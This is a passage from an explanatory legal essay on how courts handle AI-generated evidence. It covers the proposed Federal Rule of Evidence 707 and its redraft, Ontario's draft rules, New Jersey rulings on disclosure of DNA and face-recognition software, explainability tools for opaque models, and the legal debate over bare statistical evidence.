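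*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, tests that worry against federal opinions issued between January 2020 and April 2026. Only nineteen discussed authentication under the provision, about three a year. The proponent had used it in just two of them. In eight, the opponent brought it up, often to argue that the proponent should have used it. In ten of the seventeen cases where the proponent had relied on something else, the court still found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. Few of the disputes concerned scales or blood pressure monitors, and most concerned phones, computers, messaging platforms and location trackers.

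The essay concludes that repeal would probably disrupt little. The same figures suggest that a proponent of AI output can usually avoid the accuracy test by authenticating the output some other way. Thirteen of the nineteen opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge, and a detective who says "this is the list the system gave me" is arguably such a witness.

Some judges insist on evidence of accuracy. A federal court in Mississippi refused to treat a UPS truck's movement data as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. A court in Louisiana, considering Google Earth screenshots of a roof, relied on Kozinski's remark in the map pin case that a proponent would have to establish the program's reliability. Nineteen written opinions are a small sample, and the evidence in them consisted mostly of records, messages, images and locations,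 not conclusions drawn by a trained model. But they suggest that how closely a court examines machine evidence currently depends a good deal on the judge.

### The August 2025 text

The committee started work on AI in 2023. It had just amended Rule 702 and wanted to keep it general, so it decided not to add machines to that rule. In August 2025 it published a separate two-sentence Rule 707 for public comment. The first sentence would require a party that offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert witness to meet Rule 702's reliability test whenever Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence coming from a person. The second would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments".

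"Machine-generated" covers both a phone's call log and a neural network's conclusions. The comparison with a human witness was meant to narrow the category. The judge imagines a person giving the same information in court and asks whether that person would have to be an expert. An expert would be needed to testify that two bullets came from the same gun, but not that a phone rang at 9:14.

This works less well when both ordinary witnesses and experts do the same job. People who know a defendant sometimes identify him from security footage as ordinary witnesses, so a prosecutor could argue that a face match needs no expert either. The better view is that the software is like a trained examiner, because it compares measurements of faces and doesn't rely on familiarity with Smith.

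The phrase "without an expert witness" covers both ways of avoiding Rule 702, the lay witness and the certificate. The exemption for simple instruments is harder to apply because the text does not define them. Capra gave scales and blood pressure monitors as examples of machines outside the rule. A breath-testing machine is familiar and fits on a desk, but it infers blood alcohol from breath alcohol, and several of Roth's examples of machine error involve it. Judges would have had to decide case by case how much an instrument could infer and still count as simple.

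### The objections

At the committee's November 2025 meeting, Furman reported that nobody had yet commented. By the time the comment period closed in February, the committee had held two hearings and received more than seventy written comments, according to its May agenda book (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Five witnesses testified at the first hearing, and Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) described the lawyers there as sceptical.

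Furman reports that most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A company that proves its case with server logs and delivery scans does not want a reliability hearing over each one. The rule's comparison to a human witness should spare the company most of those hearings, but it may have to litigate that comparison first. A rule limited to a computer's conclusions would not cover the call log but would still cover the DNA calculation.

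A few commentators considered the rule premature. One witness had searched the case law for an attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert and found none. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts are already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both may be right, since the witness was looking for generative AI, and police forces have used other kinds of AI, such as face recognition and gunshot detection, for years.

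A search of written opinions also misses evidence that nobody challenged. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts an example from the committee's work on deepfakes. An informant in Texas gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment, and prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explaining why on the docket. The committee heard about it because a judge mentioned it in a survey response. Nobody has established that generative AI was involved, but a search for rulings on fabricated evidence would not have found the case.

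The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-enterprise legal group, agreed with the rule's aim but opposed its text, arguing in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the wording would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics feared that parties would replace experts with software. At present, a company that wants to prove lost profits with a program instead of an economist cannot be sure how a judge will react. A rule that set out the conditions would give the company a procedure for using the program, which is cheaper than an economist.

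In the note to its later draft, which Furman reproduces, the committee says it does not want to encourage parties to choose AI over live experts and intends the rule to protect the other side when they do. No existing rule clearly stops parties from offering AI output without an expert, so Rule 707 would make such evidence harder to admit than it is now. The rule could still encourage the practice, because lawyers may be more willing to do something a rule describes than something no rule clearly prohibits.

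The Justice Department objected that the rule would duplicate existing law. The American Bar Association also called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The best support for this view is Rule 701, which since 2000 has barred ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that rest on specialized knowledge. The committee added that bar to stop parties from passing off experts as lay witnesses, and a judge could apply the same reasoning to an operator who reports a machine's opinion. But Rule 701 limits only the witness's own opinions, and the operator offers none. When the output is admitted by certificate, no witness testifies at all. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the draft, arguing that AI outputs often function like expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

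Some commentators, including one of the hearing witnesses, disagreed with the committee's approach and wanted separate requirements for AI evidence. The committee objected that the same program would then face different tests depending on whether an expert presented its output, and that parties would choose the easier test.

### The May 2026 redraft

The committee responded with a much longer text, which Furman prints in full with a draft explanatory note. The new text replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and explicitly puts the burden of proof on the proponent. The proponent must also give reasonable notice before offering the evidence, so that the opponent has a fair chance to prepare.

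The largest change in the redraft is that the proponent must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the court may rely on other proof, and the committee gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low rate of error. Some commentators had wanted an expert every time, while others thought that unbiased validation tests could establish reliability or that future systems might validate themselves.

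There is a reason to require exceptional circumstances even when the proof is a good validation study, which is often better evidence than an expert's assurance. A study seldom shows by itself that it fits the case. An expert will usually have to say whether a test on passport photographs is relevant to a blurred still from a ceiling camera. The committee gives no sign that a party's inability to pay for an expert would count as exceptional. This could hurt poor defendants, since the rule would apply to them as well as to prosecutors.

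The redraft requires an expert to lay the foundation for admissibility, but the expert has to convince only the judge, who decides admissibility largely free of the evidence rules. A written declaration would therefore probably be enough. The committee accepts in its draft note that the proponent could then offer the output at trial with no expert present. The jury would hear the conclusion, and the opponent would have nobody to question about it.

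Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, raised this problem in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, asking whether evidence that has cleared the threshold can be meaningfully tested at trial without a sponsoring expert. The committee suggests that the opponent could introduce reports, call its own expert or point out the system's inconsistent results, and that the judge should consider warning jurors that machines make mistakes. These measures leave the opponent to find and pay for the explanation. Requiring the proponent's expert to testify before the jury would solve the problem, but Rule 702 would then apply anyway and Rule 707 would add little.

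The redraft replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts that a court may judicially notice. The new exemption suits the map pin, since Kozinski's court took judicial notice of how Google Earth places a pin.

The new definition of AI comes from a 2020 Act of Congress and covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system need not have learned from examples, so a car's route planner appears to qualify. It is less clear whether a breath-testing machine does, because a measurement is not obviously a prediction. The change may therefore have made the rule both vaguer and too narrow. The programming mistake that altered DNA statistics in Queensland was in ordinary software, and the rule would not protect a defendant harmed by such a mistake if the court decided that the program was not AI. It would be better to limit the rule to conclusions rather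 than to AI, because a conclusion from either kind of program can mislead jurors.

In its draft note, the committee lists matters for judges to consider. These include:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anybody has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce the output
- whether independent evaluators have tested it and can obtain research licences
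- whether the opponent has received the kind of information that a human expert would have to disclose

The fourth is close to what Roth has long asked for, and she attended the May meeting as an invited guest.

The committee also writes that when nobody can explain a system, the court should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The proponent may overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by proving, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors.

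According to the note, output that passes Rule 702 or 707 automatically meets the accuracy requirement of Rule 901(b)(9), but meeting that requirement is not enough to get AI output admitted.

### The chatbot answer and the face match

Without a new rule, a police officer could try to tell the jury that ChatGPT read the case file and named Smith. A hearsay objection would fail because ChatGPT is not a person, and the officer could authenticate the answer by describing what they typed and what appeared. The defence would be left to argue that the answer would mislead the jury far more than it would help. Most judges would surely agree, but the ruling is discretionary and appeal courts seldom disturb such rulings. A judge impressed by the technology could admit the answer.

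The August text would turn the objection into a test that the prosecutor has to pass. A person who had merely read the file would not normally be allowed to tell the jury that Smith was guilty, as an expert or otherwise, because weighing the evidence is the jury's job. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the answer would not be "subject to Rule 702" if a person gave it, and so is not covered by Rule 707. A judge would probably reject this argument, since it would exempt an output on the ground that it is too objectionable for any expert to give. The prosecutor would then need a study showing how often that model, given police files, names the right person, and without one the answer would be excluded.

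The redraft leads to the same result with less argument, because the prosecutor must give notice and would ordinarily also need an expert, who could not make up for the missing study.

The redraft would have a greater effect on more modest uses of a chatbot. If the officer had asked it to translate a text message from Spanish, the answer might be accurate and useful. But translation calls for specialized knowledge, so the rule would apply, and the prosecutor would ordinarily have to find an expert on the model. Hiring a translator would be simpler. That is perhaps the right outcome when a person's liberty depends on the message, but it would be expensive in a dispute over a small debt.

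The current rules could let a detective testify that the face-matching system returned Smith's photograph, whatever Smith's rank on the list. Under the August text, the prosecutor would have to prove that the software works on images like the one in the case. Government tests of the product might be enough for a sharp, front-facing picture but would help little with a bad one. Under the redraft, a prosecutor would ordinarily need an expert for either kind of picture. A prosecutor who needs an expert anyway would do better with a trained examiner who can compare the two photographs, and Rule 702 governs the examiner. The redraft's main effect on face matches might be to stop detectives from testifying about them.

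Neither version would cover a common use of face searches, because nobody offers the software's output as evidence. The police treat the match as a lead and show Smith's photograph to an eyewitness, and the prosecution offers only the eyewitness's identification at trial. The software may still have shaped the whole case by picking an innocent man who looks like the robber.

### Delay

The committee agreed in May 2026 that it had changed the rule too much to adopt it without a second round of public comment, but decided not to open one yet. James Dever, the judge who chairs the parent committee, had suggested letting technology experts examine the draft first, partly to find out whether a rule is needed. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, called this a dramatic delay, while Furman thought a year's delay was reasonable to get the rule right.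 According to the Texas essay, the rule could not take effect before December 2029, more than four years after the committee first published it.

The committee met the experts in Boston on 15 October. The public accounts mostly cover deepfakes, the subject of the opening panel. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said people can't tell the output of recent models from authentic material. The panel also included Hany Farid of Dartmouth, a leading specialist in image forensics, and a scientist from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

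Anderson's forecast matters for Rule 707 because a detection program's verdict is AI output. If she is right, a party who wanted to show the jury that verdict would struggle to prove the program reliable. The same party might still use it earlier to persuade the judge that a video deserves an inquiry, which could affect whether the jury sees the video, because the evidence rules mostly do not bind judges on preliminary questions.

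The committee has not adopted either version of Rule 707. Bellin wrote in October, in the abstract that Solum reproduced, that the proposal had not survived its comment period. That is true of the August text, but the redraft was still under study. According to the Law360 article on the rulemaking, officials are moving towards shelving the project because of concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking compared with the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI.

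### The states and Ontario

Most states model their evidence rules on the federal ones, so if the federal rule were shelved, many of them would have no text to copy. Colorado's evidence committee put the proposed federal rule on its agenda in December 2025 and scheduled its next meeting for a year later (Colorado Supreme Court, *Agenda*, 2025). Bellin reports that the states have been unable to agree on a solution.

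Some states have acted on part of the problem. Louisiana changed its civil procedure code in 2025 to require lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. The requirement targets fabricated evidence, so a lawyer who offers a genuine printout of a bad prediction complies with it. In New York, Judge Schopf went further in *Weber* by requiring disclosure and a hearing for AI-generated evidence, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

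Ontario has taken a different approach to acknowledged AI evidence. Its Civil Rules Committee consulted the profession in 2025 and has since sent the province's attorney general what its chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, calls a "seriously amended set of rules." He expected the revised text to appear in November 2026. As Wilbur describes the draft, a court may require the proponent to identify the AI system, its training data, the inputs and prompts, and the evidence that it is valid and reliable. The committee is particularly concerned about unrepresentative samples and discrimination prohibited by Ontario's human rights code.

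By this account, the Ontario judge's power does not depend on whether an expert presents the output, so Ontario avoids the gap that troubled the American committee. The judge has discretion instead of the fixed test in the American drafts, so a party can ask for a great deal of information but cannot be sure in advance which questions the judge will think worth asking. The rules would also cover only civil cases, while the strongest American complaints come from criminal ones.

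Ontario's draft is stricter about undisclosed AI evidence. If a court finds that an item is undisclosed AI-generated content, the draft presumes it inadmissible, whereas the American deepfake draft still lets the proponent prove that a challenged item is authentic. Ontario's presumption gives parties a strong reason to disclose. Depending on how the final text defines AI-generated content, it could also apply to a genuine but blurred video that someone ran through an enhancement program without saying so.

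Lauwers's committee found prompts the most awkward issue. He gives the example of asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity, or lack of productivity, with that of colleagues. The two prompts would produce materially different answers, and an employer defending a dismissal has a reason to choose the second. But prompts can reveal a party's litigation strategy, and solicitor-client privilege arguably protects them. The draft therefore gives the opponent no automatic right to see them. The judge may ask for them and, if the employer refuses, may exclude the AI's answer because nobody can tell how far the prompt distorted it.

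## Opacity: whether an unexplained output can be reliable

Lawyers tend to call AI systems black boxes whether their workings are secret, complex or inexplicable, but the remedies differ. Secrecy means that an employer withholds its prompts, say, or a vendor refuses to show how its product works, and a court can order disclosure. Complexity means that the code is available but few people can read it, so the opponent needs an expert, time and money. Inexplicability means that an expert could inspect every line of code and every weight and still be unable to say why the system gave a particular answer. Neither disclosure nor more spending will fix that, so the court has to decide whether good test results can take the place of an explanation.

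One product can be opaque in all of these ways, as commercial face recognition software usually is.

### The source code of a DNA program

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man a few blocks away and recovered a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. The DNA on the revolver did not meet the criteria for ordinary analysis, so the state sent the laboratory's data to Cybergenetics. The company's program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to both the revolver and the mask.

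New Jersey's criminal courts used the Frye test at the time, and Pickett wanted his expert to examine the source code before the judge ruled on admissibility. Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's creator, replied that the code was a trade secret. Cybergenetics offered to let his expert inspect the code under video surveillance, at a place the company chose, with only handwritten notes allowed and an automatic $1,000,000 fine for any breach. The expert, Nathaniel Adams, objected that he could not examine a program properly without running it.

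In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered disclosure of the software's code and the records of its design, testing, bugs and changes, under a protective order that confines the material to the case and penalises leaks. A defendant must first show a "particularized need". The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how to protect the company's property; and any other factors particular to the case.

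The state mainly argued that validation had already established TrueAllele's reliability. Of the thirty-six validation studies, only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those. None of the thirty-six had checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method. The court also worried about the history of FST, a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. FST had passed validation studies too, but after a federal judge released its code, reviewers found that the program sometimes dropped part of the data with no warning to the user, which could overstate the evidence against a suspect. Eighteen courts had refused to order a review of TrueAllele's code, but the New Jersey judges gave this little weight because those courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony and on one another's rulings.

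The state had a fair answer in STRmix, because testing rather than reading the code had first revealed that program's errors. The company behind it, STRmix (2021), also complained that some of what outside groups had told the court about its software was incorrect. Testing and reading probably catch different mistakes, since a test reveals wrong answers on the samples somebody thought to try, while a reader may notice a rarely applied rule that no sample triggered.

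### The search that found a suspect

Two years later the same court ordered disclosure about face recognition software whose output the prosecution did not plan to offer at trial. The case concerned the robbery of a shop in West New York, New Jersey. State investigators ran a still from the security video through a face search, found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York police. A detective there chose a still and returned Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match", and two shop employees picked his photograph from sets of six. Arteaga denied any involvement and said he had never been to New Jersey, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024).

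His lawyers asked for thirteen items, including the software's name and version, its source code and error rates, every edited copy of the still, the full list of candidates, and the analyst's notes and training. The prosecution supplied the candidate lists and the matched photographs with their scores. The trial judge refused the rest, reasoning that the software had merely produced a photograph and that the witnesses had made the identification.

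The appeal judges disagreed in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). If the software had picked the wrong man, none of the six photographs shown to the witnesses was of the robber. Another candidate on the list might have been the robber, and a careless search would have cast doubt on the whole investigation. The court held that withholding the material would deprive Arteaga of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair proceedings. It also made the state responsible for obtaining the material, because the technology was new to New Jersey's courts. It still allowed the witnesses' identifications because it considered the procedure flawed but not hopelessly so.

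In June 2026 the state's highest court limited that ruling in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). Police investigating a murder had run a man's Instagram picture through a face search, and one set of results ranked Tybear Miles eighth out of ten. The trial judge ordered the state to produce the thirteen items on Arteaga's list. Justice Fasciale, who had also written the Pickett opinion, rejected this as a mechanical use of the list. The state had to identify the software, its version, the available error rates, the database and the operator, and show how the police had used the software, including any edits to the picture. It did not have to produce the source code unless Miles showed a particularized need, and his lawyer had told the court that he did not know how helpful the code would be.

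EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026), a notice from a privacy group that had filed a brief, describes the ruling as requiring disclosure of any use of facial recognition in criminal cases. The court was a little more cautious, basing its ruling on the facts of the case and adding that such basic information will be the necessary minimum in most others.

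With a trained system, it makes sense to ask for the basic information first, because the source code reveals little about how the system behaves. Any competent lawyer can see from that information that somebody edited a picture or that seven candidates ranked above the client. In *Miles* even the basic facts were missing. The prosecution had produced four pages of results, but the state police had no record of a search, and it was unclear where the results had come from.

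### How owners resist disclosure

Companies that resist disclosing evidence about their AI systems usually give reasons, which Cen, Ismael and Zheng's *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* sorts into two groups. A company may argue that the other side has not shown it needs the material, or that producing it would be too expensive or do too much harm to trade secrets or users' privacy. Together these objections can keep the other side from getting the material, because it cannot show why it needs the material without seeing it.

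In *Chubbs* (2015), a California appeal court refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code, partly because the defence expert had shown a good understanding of the published method. Cen and colleagues answer that many different programs could fit a published method, and the error may lie in the details of the one the company built. FST is evidence for their view, because its publications did not mention the dropped data.

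Owners can also grant access that is hard to use. In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, the company gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines to search its training data. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, much of their work disappeared from one machine, and each side blamed the other.

Cen and colleagues suggest that courts treat different kinds of access as partly interchangeable. A company that fears losing its code might offer supervised testing and its internal test results instead of the code. They propose that a judge ask whether the party requesting access could prove its claim with what it already has, and whether it could do so if it had everything the owner has. If the party needs more access and more would help, the judge would compare the benefit of access with the risk to the owner, measuring both in money. The benefit is what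 it would cost the party to build equivalent access itself.

This approach suits a dispute between companies better than a prosecution. Pickett had no claim to prove and needed only a reasonable doubt, and the price of rebuilding TrueAllele is a poor guide to the harm a wrong conviction would do him. Substitution is still useful in criminal cases if the defence chooses the tests, because the system's owner would tend to pick inputs that it handles well.

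### Code that few people can read

Disclosure in *Pickett* meant access to all 170,000 lines of TrueAllele's code. Perlin estimated that somebody reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it all. He used this to argue against disclosure, but it also supports giving the reviewer proper tools. Adams wanted to compile and run the program, copy out relevant passages, and consult specialists in biology and statistics. He could use the bug reports and change logs to decide where to look, and the design documents to learn what each part should do.

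Perlin's estimate also assumed that a person would read the code line by line. AI coding tools can now search a program of that size far faster, though an expert must still check what they flag, and a protective order may bar the tools from the inspection computer. Judges who order disclosure should therefore also set the conditions for inspection, including whether the expert may use these tools.

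Jurors need an expert who understands the program well enough to say whether an error would have changed the result in this case, but they don't need to understand it themselves.

### Systems nobody can explain

In ordinary software, a reader can find the line of code that determined the output. A neural network reaches its answer by multiplying and adding millions of numbers, almost none of which means anything by itself. Disclosing those numbers lets an expert run the network but does not explain it. A chatbot will give reasons if asked, but those are further output and may not describe how it reached its answer.

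Juan Durán, a philosopher of science, thinks a court can do without an explanation of an AI's output. His position, computational reliabilism, applies an older philosophical idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. In work on computer simulations, he and Nico Formanek listed grounds for trusting a program that nobody fully understands: testing and validation, stable results when inputs or assumptions vary, a history of success, and the judgement of experts. *From Understanding to Justifying* (2024), which Durán wrote with several co-authors, applies the view to forensic algorithms.

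Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone found out how it relieved pain. Similarly, nobody can say exactly what a police dog smells or how it decides, but in *Florida v. Harris* (2013) the US Supreme Court held that good performance in training or certification can be enough reason to trust its alert.

The most persuasive argument for reliabilism is that human experts cannot always explain their judgements either. Face examiners cannot fully explain how they recognise a face, and the reasons they give may be constructed afterwards. Bite mark examiners explained their conclusions at length, but their method was unreliable. A judge who insists on explanations may therefore prefer a well-explained method to an accurate one.

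However, the comparisons with drugs and dogs are weaker than they look. A patient takes a drug for their own benefit and can stop if it fails, whereas a defendant is harmed by a mistake and may never be able to prove it. *Harris* was about probable cause for a search, which soon reveals whether the dog was right. Dogs also pick up the wrong signals. In a 2011 experiment, researchers told handlers that some spots in a building were marked, then had them search it with their dogs. The building contained no drugs or explosives, but the handlers reported alerts in most of the searches.

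In *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics* (2023), Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist there, argue that the accused should have a right to "glass box" systems, whose workings people can follow. A defendant usually claims that the system is wrong in their own case, not that it is bad on average. That is hard to argue without knowing what the system relied on. With a human witness, counsel can ask about the conditions in which she saw something, such as whether the street light was on, even if she is right 99% of the time.

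Garrett and Rudin add that requiring an explanation often doesn't reduce accuracy, because simple models can be as accurate as opaque ones. If so, the state has little excuse for using an opaque model, and they would require the state to justify doing so. The US federal committee's draft note falls between the two positions. Under it, courts would usually exclude an inexplicable system but could admit its output if strong validation studies supported it.

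### Where simple models keep up

The best evidence that simple, transparent models can be as accurate as opaque ones comes from risk scores. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. On records from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time and the formula about 67%. Rudin and her colleagues got similar accuracy from a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences. A defendant could check every step of the formula or the rules by hand. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin court did not require that defendants be able to check COMPAS in this way.

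Simple models do well here because each input, such as age, already means something, and because reoffending is so hard to predict that added complexity does little to improve accuracy. But simplicity does not guarantee reliability. In the same figures, a formula that anyone can follow was still wrong about a third of the time.

Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's group built networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples. Such a network might identify a bird because its head resembles that of a known species. These networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. Other researchers later found that they can treat two image patches as alike when people see no resemblance, so the explanation may be less clear than it seems. For language, no model that people can follow step by step performs nearly as well as a modern chatbot.

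Garrett and Rudin's claim is therefore convincing for the risk score. It matters less for the DNA calculation, because people wrote down its statistical model, and the main obstacles to understanding it are secrecy and complexity. A court that demanded a glass box might have to do without face-matching systems and chatbots.

### A program that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a program compares a still of a robber with Smith's photograph and reports a match. In validation, it correctly matched 4,950 of 5,000 pairs of photographs showing the same person and wrongly matched 50 of 5,000 pairs showing different people. A match is therefore 99 times as probable if the photographs show the same person (99%) as if they show different people (1%).

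The robber's still and Smith's photograph both have strong yellow lighting, which was the main cause of the match. Only 100 of the different-person pairs in the validation study shared such lighting, and the program wrongly matched 40 of them. It wrongly matched only 10 of the other 4,900. The headline likelihood ratio of 99 is correct for the study's pairs as a whole. But if the program recognises the same person equally well in yellow light, the ratio is about 2.5 (99% divided by 40%) for a pair like Smith's and about 485 for ordinary pairs.

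A program's average accuracy is a sensible starting point when a court knows nothing unusual about the case, but it cannot show whether the case belongs to a group in which the program does much worse. Lau and Biedermann, in *Assessing AI Output in Legal Decision-Making with Nearest Neighbors*, compare relying on average accuracy to an appeal court reviewing a judgment by looking up how often other courts have reversed that judge. Nobody would accept such a review, even if the reversal rate were a fair measure of the judge's ability.

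A reliabilist can reply that the validation study was too coarse. The remedy is to measure accuracy in yellow light, which doesn't require understanding the network. An expert could also correct the colour of the still and run the program again. If the match disappears, the original output is nearly worthless as evidence against Smith, although he may still be the robber.

This is a good reply once somebody suspects that the lighting affected the output. Supporters of Garrett and Rudin's view can reply that nobody would suspect it without seeing what the program relied on, and that an expert cannot test every irrelevant factor. On balance, an unexplained output can be reliable enough to admit, but only if validation covers the conditions of the case and the accused can rerun the system with changed inputs. An explanation is useful mostly because it suggests which inputs to change.

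### What explanation tools add

Some tools try to explain an opaque system from outside. A heat map colours the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. Other tools estimate how much each input contributed, or search for the smallest change that would have reversed the result. In Smith's case, a heat map that was brightest on the wall behind him would give the defence a strong lead.

A heat map centred on a man's face does not show which feature of the face the program relied on. The map would look the same whether the program used the shape of his nose or the yellow light reflecting off it. Cynthia Rudin has published two nearly identical heat maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "husky" and one for "flute". In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of trained networks and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps. Those maps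 reflected the picture more than anything the network had learned.

An expert should treat a heat map as a hypothesis about which parts of the input influenced the output, and test it by changing those parts. A proponent who offers a reassuring heat map instead of a validation study adds little evidence that the output is reliable.

### Nearest neighbours

Lau and Biedermann propose asking for the training examples that the system treats as most similar to the case at hand. Lawyers already do something like this when they look for the closest precedent. Many AI systems compare two items as a face search does, by measuring the distance between the lists of numbers that represent them.

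Song titles can show how a program finds nearest neighbours. For "Lightly Row, Gently Row", a simple program counts two for "row" and one each for "lightly" and "gently", then scales the counts so that long and short titles are comparable. The distance to "Row, Row, Row Your Boat" is 0.72 and the distance to "Speed, Bonnie Boat" is 1.41, so the first is the nearer neighbour. The numbers in a face-comparison system are harder to read, but the system can still list a face's nearest neighbours.

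When a system sorts cases into categories, the examples in its data most similar to a given case should usually belong to the category it chose. If a risk score rates a defendant high but the most similar people in the data did not reoffend, the judge has a reason to ask why. If even the most similar person is very different from the defendant, the data contain no real precedent for the case.

When the system must pick out one person, the neighbours are rival candidates. If the second-ranked face looks as much like the robber as Smith's does, the court should be cautious. Lau and Biedermann also suggest looking up the neighbours of the chosen candidate. If many of them resemble the robber as closely as Smith does, his face is a common type and the match is weaker evidence. If none does, the match may be distinctive, or the database may be too small.

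The method could work well in the yellow light example. Photographs near Smith's might show men who look nothing like him, all in yellow light, and a juror could see the problem without any mathematics. It would fail if the irrelevant feature were invisible to people, such as a trace left by one model of camera. The neighbouring photographs also do not show how a neural network reached its answer, because the network does not compare Smith's photograph with each of them to produce that answer.

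A system can also measure similarity differently from the way a person judges it. Lau and Biedermann reproduce two pictures of the actor Owen Wilson, one altered by researchers, that any viewer would take for the same man but that some face recognition programs fail to match. Such a difference does not always count against the system, since a program may detect a real pattern that people miss, but the party offering its output should have to produce evidence of that.

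Finding the neighbours in the training data requires access to that data, or the company's cooperation in searching it, but not the source code. For face recognition, the data consists of photographs of strangers. A defendant who asks for the neighbours will face the trade secret and privacy objections again, though a dozen photographs under a protective order should be much easier to obtain than the whole program.

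## Statistical evidence: why courts distrust bare numbers

A program that is right 99% of the time may still be wrong about a particular defendant, and courts faced a version of this problem long before AI. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced Betty Smith off a Massachusetts road at night, and she could not describe the bus. She sued the only company with a franchise to run buses on that street. The trial judge ruled for the company, and the state's highest court agreed because the evidence showed at most that the "mathematical chances" somewhat favoured her claim.

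Scholars call evidence bare, or naked, statistical evidence when it makes a claim probable only through how often something occurs in a group, such as one company's share of the buses on a street. Individualized evidence concerns the particular event or person, such as testimony from someone who saw the bus. Courts often refuse to base a verdict on bare statistics, though Ross, in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, notes some disagreement about how routine this is.

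### Three imaginary cases

Most of the debate concerns three imaginary cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes. In the blue bus case, which goes back to a 1971 article by the law professor Laurence Tribe, a bus runs over Mrs Brown. Blue Bus owns 80% of the buses in town and Red Bus owns the rest. Brown is colour-blind, and nobody else saw the accident. Other versions use 60% or 75%, but the problem is the same with any share over half.

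The philosopher Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so honest spectators cannot prove they paid. The organisers sue one spectator, who is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher. In a common variant, only 300 people paid, which raises the probability to 70%.

Charles Nesson, a law professor at Harvard, devised the criminal example. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill a guard. The other takes no part, but nobody can tell which one he is. If prosecutors charge one of the hundred at random, he is 99% likely to be guilty.

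Most people think that the bus company, the spectator and the prisoner should all win. Yet a civil claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and 80% is well above that. The criminal standard is much higher, but courts regularly convict on evidence that is probably less than 99% reliable. Suppose instead that the two companies run equal numbers of buses, and a witness who is right 70% of the time in that light says the bus was blue. Few people would object if Brown won, even though the probability that Blue Bus is responsible has fallen to 70%.

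Probability theory treats the two kinds of evidence alike. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after hearing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If Blue Bus owns 80% of the buses, the odds that the bus was blue start at 4 to 1, and no evidence about the accident itself changes them. If the companies are the same size and a witness who is right 80% of the time says the bus was blue, the odds start even. The testimony is four times as probable if the bus was blue (80%) as if it was red (20%), so the odds become 4 to 1.

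These cases assume that the numbers are correct, which real courts cannot do. A Los Angeles jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins of a 1964 robbery after a mathematician multiplied the assumed frequencies of features such as a ponytail and a yellow convertible, and calculated that one couple in 12 million would have them all. But nobody had reliably measured the frequencies, and the features were not independent, since a man with a beard is more likely than others to have a moustache. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. Rejecting that figure needs no special theory because it was wrong, but this does not explain why a correct figure should not be enough.

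### How mock jurors decide

The psychologist Gary Wells published experiments on this in 1992. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) describes the design. Mock jurors read about Mrs Prob, a colour-blind woman who was suing the Blue Bus Company because a bus had killed her dog. Only Blue Bus and the Grey Bus Company used the road. In one version, an official testified that Blue Bus accounted for 80% of the traffic. In another, an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes away had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and records showed that his log was right 80% of the time. The jurors estimated the probability that Blue Bus was responsible and then gave a verdict.

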